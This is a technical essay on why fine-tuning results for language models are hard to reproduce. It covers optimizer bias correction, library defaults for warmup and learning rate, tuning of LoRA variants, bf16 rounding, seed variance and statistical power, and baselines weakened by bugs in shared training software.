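Zhang and colleagues trained the large BERT with 50 seeds on each of four small datasets, once with BERTAdam and once with corrected Adam. Without the correction, many of the models did no better than guessing. On RTE, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, 48% of the runs scored below 55%, close to chance. With the correction, scores varied much less between seeds on all four datasets.

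These runs used warmup over the first 10% of steps. But each dataset had fewer than 10,000 examples, so three epochs at a batch size of 32 took at most about 940 steps, and warmup took at most 94. At step 94, an uncorrected update is still 3.3 times too large. The correction made no difference on the full version of MNLI, a much larger dataset, as expected if the error fades early in the run.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020) found in *On the Stability of Fine-Tuning BERT* that the gradients in the lower layers became vanishingly small in failed runs, so the loss hardly moved. On RTE, adding Adam's bias correction made fine-tuning BERT and ALBERT more reliable and allowed higher learning rates. The benefit was smaller for RoBERTa, which was more stable to begin with.

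They also tested the popular explanation that small datasets cause the failures. When they trained on only 1,000 examples for three epochs, many runs failed. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many steps as the full dataset would have taken, no runs failed on two of the three datasets, and only one of 25 failed on the third. So the number of steps mattered rather than the size of the dataset, and training longer with a smaller learning rate was an alternative to bias correction. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that longer training could compensate for BERTAdam's lack of bias correction.

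The omission also affected research on making BERT's fine-tuning more stable. Several groups had tested their proposed methods against a baseline that used BERTAdam. Zhang and colleagues corrected the optimizer, reset some of BERT's upper layers and trained for longer. When they retested some of the methods with these changes, most of the reported benefit disappeared.

Laing and Orvieto argue that the correction is not needed. They pretrained a language model of 160 million weights with and without it, at a range of learning rates. With a warmup over the first 10% of steps and a cosine decay, the best result was the same either way. With a constant learning rate, leaving out the correction made the result worse when the constants were 0.9 and 0.999, but slightly better when both were 0.95.

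Their conclusion holds for someone who tunes the learning rate in the software that will do the training. People replicating a result usually reuse a learning rate that another team tuned in different software. Laing and Orvieto found that, even with warmup, Adam with the usual constants was more sensitive to the learning rate without bias correction, so reusing a learning rate is riskier without the correction. The main numerical libraries now all include it, so this fault should be rare in new work, but learning rate schedules still vary a great deal.

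### How libraries count warmup and decay

Recipes give the warmup length either as a number of steps or as a share of the run. The two agree only if the total number of training steps stays the same, and that number depends on the total batch size. Hugging Face's *Trainer* computes the total batch size as the micro-batch size times the number of accumulation steps times the number of data-parallel devices (groups of GPUs that each process different examples).

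Suppose a team trains for one epoch on 32,000 examples, with micro-batches of 8 on one GPU and no accumulation. The run has 4,000 steps, so a 3% warmup takes 120 steps. On eight GPUs with the same settings, the total batch is 64 and the run has 500 steps, so a 3% warmup takes 15. If the warmup is instead fixed at 120 steps, it covers 24% of the eight-GPU run.

Setting warmup as a share of training keeps the number of warmup examples constant when the batch size changes, at 960 in this case. Setting it as a number of steps instead gives Adam's averages the same number of updates in which to settle. Neither convention is right in general, so anyone who changes the batch size has to decide whether to keep the examples or the steps constant.

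Adding GPUs does not always increase the batch in the same proportion. If two GPUs share the layers of one copy of the model, they process the same examples, so eight GPUs count as four data-parallel devices. With 8 examples per device per optimizer step, the total batch is 32, not 64.

Codebases can also differ in what they count as a step. Hugging Face documents that a step in TRL is an optimizer step, however many micro-batches it contains. If a hand-written loop instead advances the schedule after every micro-batch, then with eight accumulation steps the warmup ends after one-eighth of the intended optimizer steps. The learning rate reaches zero after one-eighth of the data, and the rest of the run doesn't change the model. The loss curve would flatten, which could easily be mistaken for convergence.

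NVIDIA's *Optimizer and Scheduler Configuration* lists three ways to set the warmup: in iterations, in samples, or as a fraction of the decay period. Users cannot mix iterations and samples. They set the decay period separately from the length of training, so if the decay ends halfway through the run, a "10% warmup" is 5% of the training.

A learning rate schedule that decays to a planned endpoint must have that endpoint set in advance, so TRL requires the user to specify a maximum number of steps when the data is a stream of unknown length. If the user specifies 1,000 steps but stops the run at 500, a linear schedule has lowered the learning rate by only about half, and the last updates are much larger than the recipe's author intended.

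After the warmup, most fine-tuning recipes use a linear or a cosine decay. If $s$ runs from 0 at the end of warmup to 1 at the end of training, the learning rates are

$$\eta_{\text{linear}} = \eta_{\max}(1-s), \qquad \eta_{\text{cosine}} = \eta_{\max}\,\frac{1+\cos(\pi s)}{2}.$$

A quarter of the way through training, the linear schedule is at 75% of the peak and the cosine schedule is at 85%. Both are at 50% halfway through, and at three-quarters the linear schedule is at 25% and the cosine at 15%. Their averages are equal, so swapping one for the other changes when the model learns fastest but hardly changes how far its weights can move in total. Some cosine schedules end at a floor instead of zero, and a floor of 10% of the peak raises the average to 55%.

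The default schedule in the Transformers Trainer comes from a function named for a linear schedule with warmup, but the default number of warmup steps is zero, according to Sentence Transformers' *Training Arguments*, which lists the settings that library inherits from Transformers. A user who accepts the defaults therefore gets linear decay without warmup.

### Other defaults that differ

The default learning rate varies even within one company's software. Hugging Face sets it to 5 × 10⁻⁵ in Transformers but overrides this with 2 × 10⁻⁵ in TRL, so moving a script from Transformers to TRL without setting a learning rate cuts it by 60%. The example script in Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* replaces the Transformers defaults with a cosine schedule, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.01. Predibase, which sells fine-tuning as a service, uses 2 × 10⁻⁴ with a 3% warmup,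 but it trains LoRA adapters by default, and those usually need a higher rate.

Batch size is harder to carry over because it is tied to the learning rate. Predibase's default is a total batch of 16, while TRL's default is 8 per device, so only TRL's total grows when a user adds GPUs. There are rules for adjusting the learning rate to a new batch size, but the evidence for any one of them is mixed.

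Marek, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models*, pretrained a small model at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 and searched for the best settings at each. When the batch grew from 1 to 1,024, the best learning rate rose only about threefold, whereas the common square-root rule would have raised it 32-fold. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, trained LoRA adapters on mathematics problems and found a much steeper relation, with an eightfold larger batch needing a learning rate about 5.6 times higher. Doubling the batch would therefore mean raising the learning rate by about 12% under the first result and about 80% under the second. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which would apply to a new recipe, so it is safer to tune the rate again.

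Marek and colleagues also found that the best value of $\beta_2$ depends on the batch size. They describe it by its half-life, the number of training tokens after which an old gradient counts half as much. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$ the half-life is 693 steps, and with 0.95 it is 13.5. To keep it constant in tokens when the batch changes from $B$ to $B^*$, they set

$$\beta_2^* = \beta_2^{\,B^*/B}.$$

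A $\beta_2$ of 0.95 at a batch size of 16 becomes 0.997 at a batch size of 1. With this adjustment, Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on mathematics one example at a time and got results as good as with batches of 16. An earlier study had concluded that small batches train worse. When they repeated its experiment with $\beta_2$ adjusted, the disadvantage disappeared.

They also found that errors in the settings matter much more with large batches. At a batch size of 1, every learning rate they tried gave nearly the best loss, while at large batch sizes the loss rose sharply on either side of the best learning rate. If this carries over to fine-tuning, a recipe with a large batch will be harder to reproduce from an incomplete description.

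Weight decay probably matters much less in fine-tuning. EasyDeL, a training library for Google's JAX, has the same default of 0.01 as verl. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, this default shrinks each weight by a fraction of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per step, or 0.2% over 10,000 steps. The Trainer exempts biases and normalization weights from the decay, and a codebase that doesn't would differ by even less.

The effect of gradient clipping is harder to judge from the settings alone. Clipping multiplies the whole gradient by $\min(1,\, c/\lVert g\rVert)$, where $\lVert g\rVert$ is the gradient's norm and $c$ is the limit. TRL and verl use a limit of 1.0 by default and EasyDeL does not clip, but this difference has no effect on a run in which the norm never exceeds 1.0. TRL logs the norm before clipping, so a team can check afterwards whether it exceeded the limit.

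Adam cancels the scale of the gradient, so clipping every step by the same factor would have almost no effect. Clipping matters when it shrinks some gradients and not others, for instance when one odd batch produces a gradient fifty times larger than those around it. Zhang and colleagues clipped at 1.0 throughout their BERT runs, but this could not prevent failures because the missing bias correction enlarges updates whatever the size of the gradient.

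The effect of the gradient clipping limit also depends on whether the codebase sums the loss over tokens or averages it. With 10,000 trained tokens in a batch, the gradient of the summed loss is 10,000 times that of the mean. A limit of 1.0 that rarely clips the gradient of the mean would therefore clip the gradient of the sum at practically every step. Copying the clipping value between codebases that differ in this way changes the training.

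### The cost of a weak recipe

Limozin and colleagues measured how much such choices can lower accuracy on a single dataset. They studied the SFT baseline in a paper on SRFT, a method that combines SFT and reinforcement learning in one stage. They used verl to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same 46,000 mathematics problems with two recipes, with three seeds for each.

| | SRFT paper's recipe | Stronger recipe |
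|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Batch size | 128 | 64 |
| Warmup | 10% | 10% |
| Decay | linear | cosine, down to 10% of the peak |
| Average score on six benchmarks | 48.3 | 53.8 |

The weaker recipe lowered the score by 5.5 points, about as much as the software bugs that the same paper reports. The standard deviations over the three seeds were 0.2 and 0.1, so the difference is too large to be due to chance. The weaker recipe scored lower on all six benchmarks, so the difference didn't come from a few odd questions either. The largest gap was on the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, where the weaker recipe scored 26.0 and the stronger one 33.6.

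Limozin and colleagues changed the learning rate, the batch size and the schedule together, so their test does not separate the effects of the three. A rough calculation suggests that the learning rate caused most of the loss in accuracy. Adam moves a weight by at most about $\eta_t$ per step, so the sum of the learning rates over a run is a rough limit on how far any weight can move. The stronger recipe trained for three epochs, or about 2,160 steps, and its learning rates add up to 0.059. If the weaker one also ran for three epochs, it had about 1,080 steps and a sum of 0.0027, which is 22 times smaller. The peak rate accounts for a factor of 10, the batch size for 2 and the schedule for 1.1.

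The weaker recipe also used a larger batch with a lower learning rate, whereas every scaling rule mentioned above raises the rate as batch size grows. Either choice might be defensible alone, but together they probably left the model undertrained.

The SRFT paper reported an average of 55.9 on these benchmarks, against 49.7 for its own baseline, a gain of 6.2 points. SRFT's margin over the reproduced baseline is slightly larger, at 7.6 points, but its margin over the stronger baseline is only 2.1. Better settings for plain SFT therefore remove about two-thirds of the published gain.

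### Does tuning remove the advantages of new methods?

The same question has come up on a larger scale for LoRA. For a weight matrix $W$, LoRA keeps $W$ fixed and computes with

$$W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin trainable matrices, the rank $r$ is their shared inner dimension, and $\alpha$ is a scaling constant. Researchers have published dozens of variants, often with large reported gains over plain LoRA. PiSSA, for example, starts $B$ and $A$ from the directions in which $W$ acts most strongly, and MiLoRA from those in which it acts most weakly. Both claimed improvements on what appear to be the same benchmarks, although their ideas are opposite.

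Lee, Ko and colleagues reviewed how 64 papers on LoRA variants chose their settings. Forty-six used a single fixed learning rate for every result, and only one tuned the learning rate, batch size and rank. The team then compared nine variants with plain LoRA, tuning the learning rate for each method. On the small model Qwen3-0.6B, the peak accuracies of all ten methods were within 0.84 points of each other.

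Their results for Gemma 3 1B on mathematics problems show how a fixed learning rate can produce a winner. These are average accuracies over three runs at a batch size of 16:

| Learning rate | Plain LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 11.2% | 16.1% |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 18.4% | 20.6% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.0% | 19.1% |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 18.0% | 13.3% |

PiSSA leads by 4.9 points at the lowest of these learning rates, and plain LoRA leads by 4.7 at the highest. The two methods are 0.6 points apart when each uses its own best rate. Either large gap would look convincing in a paper, because runs at the same setting agree closely.

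The lowest rate in the table, 2 × 10⁻⁵, is TRL's default. Hugging Face advises about 10⁻⁴ for adapters, but a user who adds LoRA to an existing script without setting the rate still gets the default. At that rate, plain LoRA would have lost almost half of its accuracy on this task.

Lee, Ko and colleagues attribute the different best learning rates to the curvature of the loss. On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature $\lambda_{\max}$ in its steepest direction, plain gradient descent overshoots further at every step if the learning rate exceeds $2/\lambda_{\max}$. At the start of training, they measured about ten times more curvature for PiSSA than for plain LoRA, and PiSSA's best learning rate on Qwen3-0.6B was about ten times lower. The theory does not strictly cover Adam, but the two measurements are consistent with it.

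Batch size can have a similar effect. In *Beware of the Batch Size*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Llama 2 7B with plain LoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA, and tuned the learning rate separately at each batch size. PiSSA did better with large batches and MiLoRA with small ones. MiLoRA's original paper had also used smaller batches than PiSSA's. Plain LoRA at its best batch size beat both. Batch size alone changed accuracy by more than 10 points.

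That seems to conflict with Lee, Ko and colleagues, who found that batch size hardly mattered once they had tuned the learning rate. The range of batch sizes probably explains the difference. Lee, Ko and colleagues got near-equal results with batches of 16 to 128, and they also report that the best achievable accuracy falls when the batch becomes too large. In Lee and Lee's main experiments, every run made one pass over the data, so a very large batch also meant very few updates.

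A third study, *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026), supports the general finding with more than 3,000 experiments on 20 variants across text and image tasks. The learning rate mattered more than any other setting, and well-tuned plain LoRA matched or beat most of the variants.

Lee, Ko and colleagues still found gaps of up to about two points on some tasks, and they mention a variant, LoRA-One, whose paper reports a gain of about 2% after a thorough search of learning rates. They did not tune the warmup or the schedule, and they tested no model larger than 13 billion weights. Their results are strong evidence against gains of 10 points or more measured at a single learning rate, but they don't rule out a real advantage of one or two points.

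LoRA also multiplies the adapter's learned update by a factor $\alpha/r$, which papers can easily leave out. Lee, Ko and colleagues set $\alpha$ equal to $r$, while He and colleagues cite studies that recommend $2r$. At the same rank and learning rate, setting $\alpha$ to $2r$ instead of $r$ doubles the effect of a given change in $B$ or $A$ on the model's output. Two teams that report the same rank and learning rate but omit $\alpha$ may therefore be training at quite different effective learning rates.

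## Rounding, random seeds and the spread between identical runs

Two codebases can compute the same AdamW update and still end up with different weights, because computers store weights with limited precision and the codebases can round them differently. Some rounding choices lower the score of every run. This drop is easy to mistake for random variation, but unlike random variation, it does not average out over several seeds.

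### What a 16-bit weight can store

Most training software does its arithmetic in bf16, a 16-bit format with 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the digits. The 32-bit format, fp32, also has 8 bits for the exponent but 23 for the digits. Both cover the same range of sizes, but bf16 has far fewer values within it. Near 0.02, neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart in bf16 and about 0.000000002 apart in fp32.

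Suppose a weight is close to 0.02 and the optimizer changes it by 0.00001, a normal step at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The result is much closer to the old bf16 value than to the next one, so rounding restores the old value. The same happens at every later step of that size. After 100 steps in one direction, the weight should have moved by 0.001, or 5%, but it hasn't changed.

Mixed-precision training normally prevents this by keeping an fp32 copy of the weights, often called the master copy. It adds each update to that copy and rounds the result to bf16 for the next forward and backward pass. If the weight started exactly on a bf16 value, the copy is more than halfway to the next bf16 value after seven steps, so the rounded weight changes too. The copy takes 4 bytes per weight, or 32 gigabytes for an 8-billion-weight model, which is a reason to leave it out.

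According to Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, rounding to bf16 always erases an update smaller than 1/512 of the weight and erases some updates of up to 1/256. Since an Adam step is rarely much larger than the learning rate, low learning rates lose the most updates. *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, 99% of weights never move at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, 90–91% at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and 36–46% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. With an fp32 copy, the same recipe moved the model between 1.5 and 14 times further at the two lower rates.

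Users can drop the fp32 copy by accident. If a user loads a model in bf16 and then turns on a trainer's mixed-precision option, the optimizer may update the bf16 weights directly. Transformers 5 and TRL have different default formats, which can therefore affect whether small updates are lost to rounding. A 16-bit default isn't always a problem. OpenRLHF has one, but DeepSpeed, which it runs on, normally keeps an fp32 copy inside the optimizer.

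### The Agaram repair run

Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan G and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, describe a Tamil and English language model that they trained from scratch and opened to the public for four days in October 2026. They then fine-tuned it at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ on 51,670 examples, many aimed at failures that visitors had run into. None of the four checkpoints they kept was good enough to release. Each got 12 of 25 tool calls exactly right, while the starting model got 14.

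An audit then found that the trainer had been updating bf16 weights without an fp32 copy, and that only about 1% of the weights had changed. This roughly matches the rule, because an update of 2 × 10⁻⁶ is too small to change any weight larger than about 0.001.

The audit did not show that rounding caused the poor result. It found that 26.9% of the examples were repair data, which may have been too many. The drop of two tool calls in 25 could also be chance. The next run had an fp32 copy and did better at chat and tool calls, but it also started from the base model, used more data and had a learning rate ten times higher, so the comparison does not show how much the copy helped.

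All of the team's earlier fine-tuning runs on this model also lacked the copy. The first used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and clearly worked, since the share of replies the model ended by itself rose from 15% to 99–100%. The missing copy therefore did little visible harm at that learning rate, but it left nearly all the weights unchanged at a tenth of that rate.

### Tests that change only the storage

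Singh's experiments are cleaner, although they use models that control robots. SmolVLA is a small model of this kind, and LeRobot is Hugging Face's library for training such models. Singh fine-tuned SmolVLA on 454 demonstrations, with three seeds per setting, and scored each model on 500 attempts at simulated tasks. The settings differed only in how the software stored the trainable weights.

| Storage of the trainable weights | Success at learning rate 10⁻⁴ | Success at learning rate 10⁻⁵ |
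|---|---|---|
| All in bf16 | 55.2% | 0.1% |
| LeRobot's default (3% in fp32, the rest in bf16) | 59.3% | 4.3% |
| All in fp32 | 69.5% | 49.3% |

Every run with fp32 weights beat every run without them. The gap of 10 points or more at the higher learning rate would have been hard to predict from the training loss, which ended at 0.30, 0.29 and 0.26 for the three rows. The size of the gap depended on the scoring. When Singh retrained the models and let the robot plan again after every 10 actions instead of every 50, the advantage of fp32 over LeRobot's default at the higher rate fell from 10.2 points to 4.2.

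Evidence on text models is more mixed. *Lost in the bf16 Cast* (2026) fine-tuned two ternary language models, which round their weights to three possible values when they run, on school mathematics problems. Updating the stored weights in bf16 instead of fp32 cut one model's accuracy from 58.79% to 0.20%. The other model's accuracy fell from 58.40% to 57.62%, well within the margin of error. The paper ran each setting only once and used a different recipe for each model. Singh also cites a study that found pure bf16 adequate for continued pretraining, and an experiment on a small language model. Without the fp32 copy, that model ended with a lower loss at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴ but a higher loss at 10⁻⁴ and below.

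These results fit together if losing small updates acts like lowering the learning rate. Lowering the rate does harm when it is already low and may help when it is too high. Two teams that report the same learning rate but store their weights differently would then be training at different effective rates, and the team without the higher-precision copy of the weights would probably get its best results at a higher reported rate than the other team.

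The fault is easy to detect by copying the weights before an optimizer step and counting how many are identical afterwards. When Singh did this with SmolVLA entirely in bf16 at the higher learning rate, between 79% and 99% of the weights were unchanged. With fp32 weights, at most 0.2% were unchanged.

### Why the same code can give different numbers

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. Just above 1, bf16 values are 0.0078 apart. If we add 0.003 to 1 and round, we get 1, and adding another 0.003 gives 1 again. But if we add the two small numbers first, we get 0.006, and adding that to 1 gives 1.0078 after rounding. The same happens in fp32 with much smaller numbers.

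A GPU adds up thousands of products by dividing them among many threads and combining the partial sums. The order in which it combines them affects the rounding, and no order gives a more correct answer than the others. Some kernels combine the sums in whatever order the threads finish, which varies from run to run. Others use a fixed order that depends on the matrix shape, so changing the micro-batch size changes the rounding. Adding devices changes the order in which they sum their gradients, and a different GPU model may use different kernels.

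The first differences are tiny, but they can grow because each gradient depends on the weights from the previous steps. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained small language models five times with different starting weights, five times with different data orders, and five times with both varied. The standard deviations of the final loss were 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082. If the two sources of randomness acted independently, their variances would add up, and varying both would give a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Either source alone therefore seems to produce most of the spread. But with only five models in each group, each standard deviation is uncertain by about a third, so the variances may still add up.

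Singh measured the effect of hardware once. With the same code and seed, a model trained on one type of consumer GPU scored 52.2% and a model trained on another type scored 48.2%, about as large a difference as a new seed made. Singh also repeated six other runs with the same seeds on the same type of GPU, and each repeat agreed with the original on at least 498 of the 500 attempts.

PyTorch has a deterministic mode that replaces kernels whose results vary between runs with deterministic ones. With fixed seeds, this mode should make a run repeat bit for bit on the same machine with the same software and settings. The deterministic kernels are often slower. FlashAttention's backward pass, for example, varies by default, and its deterministic version takes more time and memory. If an operation has no deterministic version, PyTorch stops with an error.

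Deterministic mode is useful for finding bugs, because any difference between two runs must come from something the user changed. It does not make results match between different GPUs, PyTorch versions or codebases. TRL and OpenRLHF have the same default seed, but it gives the same shuffle only if both programs draw their random numbers in the same way. A run that always gives 54.5% may still be unusually lucky or unlucky, and a team has to change the seed to find out.

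### What changes with the seed

In fine-tuning, the seed usually sets the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights, such as the classification layer added to BERT or one of the two matrices in a LoRA adapter. If the recipe uses dropout, which reduces overfitting by setting random activations to zero during training, the seed also decides which activations are zeroed. Updating all of a language model's existing weights adds no new weights, so without dropout the seed changes only the order of the examples.

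Dodge and colleagues (2020) made the best-known early measurement of this spread in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*. They fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four datasets, combining many starting values for the new layer with many data orders, and found that the two contributed about equally to the spread. Hua, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Noise Stability Regularization for Improving BERT Fine-tuning*, later trained the same model with 25 seeds per dataset and found standard deviations between 0.53 and 1.84 points. On RTE, where the spread was largest, the average score was 70.13 and the best was 72.56. Reporting only the best seed would have added 2.4 points, twice the average gain from Mixout, a published method they compared.

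*Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021) examined more sources of variation on five tasks, two of them with BERT. The largest was the division of the data into training and test examples, which most comparisons keep fixed. Repeating a run with new seeds therefore measures how a method varies on one division, and the method's advantage might be smaller on another.

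Newer measurements cover generative language models. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (2026) trained LoRA adapters on Qwen3.5-0.8B. *PRISM* (2026) fine-tuned a model that designs teams of AI agents, and in *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) coding agents such as Claude Code tried to improve Qwen3-4B-Base. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) taught models to reason in Greek. *To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a method called PriCoder to teach three models, each with about 7 billion weights, to use unfamiliar programming libraries.

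| Study | Runs per setting | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART*, LoRA runs | 3 | 0.9 to 1.6 on four tasks |
| *PRISM* | 3 | mostly below 0.6, at most 1.94 |
| *ParetoRSI-Gym* | 3 | mostly 1 to 3, at most 6.9 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | 3 | 4.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, PriCoder | 4 | 0.33 to 1.49 |

A standard deviation of about 1 point is a reasonable first guess for a single benchmark, but the spread differs so much between tasks that the guess is no substitute for measuring it. Averages over several benchmarks vary less. In PRISM, the average varied by at most 0.20 points, although one benchmark had a standard deviation of 1.94 points.

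The spread in the PriCoder scores reflects more than the effect of the seed on training. In each repeat, the model wrote a new set of 20,000 training examples before fine-tuning, and the scoring used randomly sampled answers. The scores still varied little, and the spread from training alone on a fixed dataset is probably even smaller. The spread is also tiny compared with the effect of the method, which raised one model's score from 23.4% to an average of 47.8%.

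### When one run fails

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that fine-tuning on their Greek data did not improve accuracy. They spent several weeks treating this as a problem with the data and built five more datasets, none of which helped. They then retrained one configuration with only the seed changed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a range of 7.7 points, larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured.

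The low run was much worse in some respects than in others. It scored 35.6 on logic questions, while the other two scored 56.2 and 54.0, and 41% of its answers lacked the final line that the prompt required, compared with 10% and 3%. If two teams had each trained once in their own codebases and got 76.4 and 68.7, they would almost certainly have looked for a bug.

Results like these don't follow a bell curve, and the average of 73.8 describes none of the three runs, so it is better to publish every score. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), the older model RoBERTa averaged 69.7% accuracy over ten seeds on one dataset, with a standard deviation of 13.9 points. Runs with similar accuracy can also behave quite differently. On another dataset, accuracy varied by only 2.2 points, but recall, the share of positive examples that the model found, had a standard deviation of 25.6 points.

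Safety measurements also vary with the random seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times on the same data with the same settings. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. The size of the effect varied, but fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case.

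### How many runs does a 1-point difference need?

If the scores of $n$ runs have a standard deviation of $s$, the standard errors of their mean and of the difference between two such means are

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar x) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\bar x_A - \bar x_B) = s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, the difference between two single runs has a standard error of 1.4 points. Two runs of the same method will then differ by a point or more nearly half the time. If one method really is a point better, a single run of each will put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. On these assumptions, about one pair of identical runs in five would differ by at least the 1.7 points that separate the published EntiGraph score from the rerun of its code.

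To plan a comparison, we choose how often we are willing to see a difference that isn't there (usually 5%) and how often we want to detect a real one (usually 80% or 90%, called the power). Kirouane and Petrocheilos give the standard formula for the number of runs per side, where $\sigma$ is the true standard deviation and $\Delta$ is the difference to detect:

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

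At the 5% level, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power and 1.28 for 90%. If the standard deviation and the difference are both 1 point, $n$ is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 16 runs per side, at 80% power and about 21 at 90%.

| Standard deviation | Runs per side for a 1-point difference, 80% power | 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 4 | 5 |
| 1 point | 16 | 21 |
| 2 points | 63 | 84 |
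| 4.4 points | 304 | 407 |

When the standard deviation is 1 point, the common practice of three runs per side would detect a true 1-point difference less than a quarter of the time. Three runs work well for large effects. Limozin and colleagues needed only three seeds to show that a weak recipe lowered the score by 5.5 points, because their averages hardly varied. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated that they would need about 11 runs per side for their largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 for one of 3.2 points, more than they could run in either case.

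The formula also assumes that we know the standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve and three runs give a standard deviation of 1 point, the true value could plausibly be from 0.5 to 6.3 points. Most of the figures in the table of studies are therefore rough. With 25 runs, as in the experiments of Hua and colleagues, the range narrows to between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

Research on synthetic data often depends on differences this small. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.2 billion weights on web text rewritten in different ways. Their four new rewriting methods beat the best existing dataset by 0.53 to 1.54 points on an average of 12 benchmarks. If that average had a standard deviation of 1 point across identical runs, confirming the smallest gain would take about 56 runs on each dataset, and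 confirming the largest would take about 7. The real spread is probably lower because the score averages 12 benchmarks.

Another of their results looks noisy, though. They trained a model with 2.9 billion weights on text from five sizes of the same rewriting model. From the smallest rewriting model to the largest, the scores were 13.80, 15.97, 14.75, 16.40 and 15.72. There is no obvious reason for the third to be worse than the second and fourth, so chance variation of about a point seems the likelier explanation.

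### Separating training from scoring

Some of the spread between runs comes from evaluation rather than training. A finished model's score can change between evaluations if the model samples its answers at random or if another model grades them. Kumaresan and colleagues had a language model judge the same 100 saved replies four times. The judge rated 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable, a standard deviation of 4.7 points.

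This affected one of their decisions about the repair data. In a first test with two seeds per side, adding the new data gave 3.0 more usable replies per 100 than training on old data alone, exactly the minimum they had set in advance. But the two runs on old data alone scored 8.5 points apart. Each side's score averaged two passes by the judge, so inconsistent judging could have caused a good part of that gap. When they repeated the test with three seeds, adding the new data scored 2.2 points worse than old data alone.

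The choice of test questions is another source of error, because a model's accuracy on 1,000 questions only estimates its accuracy on all questions of that kind. Kirouane and Petrocheilos put this error at ±3.4 points for their test. All three of their models answered the same questions and always chose the most likely next token, so the 7.7 points between seeds didn't come from different questions or random sampling of tokens.

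Two equally capable models will rarely get exactly the same questions right, which is enough to make their scores differ on a short test. For a model with accuracy $p$ on $N$ questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$, or 2.2 percentage points when $p$ is 50% and $N$ is 500. Singh's runs with different seeds varied by about as much as this formula predicts for 500 independent attempts, so the seeds may have produced equally good robots that succeeded on different attempts. A longer test would bring the scores of such models closer together, but Kirouane and Petrocheilos's low run would still have scored low.

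If a team trains $n$ models and scores each one $m$ times on the same questions, the variance of the average score is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar x) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_{\text{train}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{score}}^2}{m}\right).$$

Scoring a model again usually takes much less compute than training another. With a training standard deviation of 1 point and a judge as inconsistent as the one in the Agaram project, a single model scored once has a standard error of 4.8 points. Ten passes by the judge reduce this to 1.8. More passes cannot bring it below 1 point, and going lower requires training more models.

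## Bugs in shared training software and the baselines they weakened

Running more seeds reduces the effect of chance but not the effect of bugs, because every run uses the same code. In April 2026, Limozin and colleagues traced weak baselines in several papers on mathematical reasoning to two bugs in widely used training software. In their tests, the bugs together lowered an SFT model's score by 5.7 points.

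The papers proposed ways of combining SFT with reinforcement learning (RL) and reported gains over the standard practice of doing one after the other. With the bugs fixed, the standard practice scored higher on mathematics than all five new methods in the comparison.

### Mixing imitation with reinforcement learning

In RL for mathematics, the model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the final answers. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely. The usual recipe is SFT on worked solutions from a stronger model, followed by RL. Mixed-policy methods do both at once.

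Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*, proposed a mixed-policy method called LUFFY. For each problem, it groups one solution by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, with seven attempts by the model in training. Each of the eight gets a reward $R_i$ of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its weight in training depends on its advantage,

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{8}\sum_{j=1}^{8} R_j.$$

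If the model fails all seven times, DeepSeek's solution has an advantage of 7/8 and each failed attempt has −1/8, so the model mostly imitates DeepSeek's solution. If five of its attempts succeed, DeepSeek's solution has an advantage of only 1/4, the same as each of the model's own successes. LUFFY also weights each token of DeepSeek's solution according to the probability the model gave it. A token with a probability of 0.01 counts about eight times as much as it otherwise would, and a token with a probability of 0.9 counts a tenth as much.

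Yan and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which averaged 19.0 on six mathematics benchmarks. SFT raised this to 44.1, RL alone to 45.5, SFT followed by RL to 48.2, and LUFFY to 50.1. They attributed SFT's weaker result to the model's "superficial and rigid imitation" of DeepSeek's solutions.

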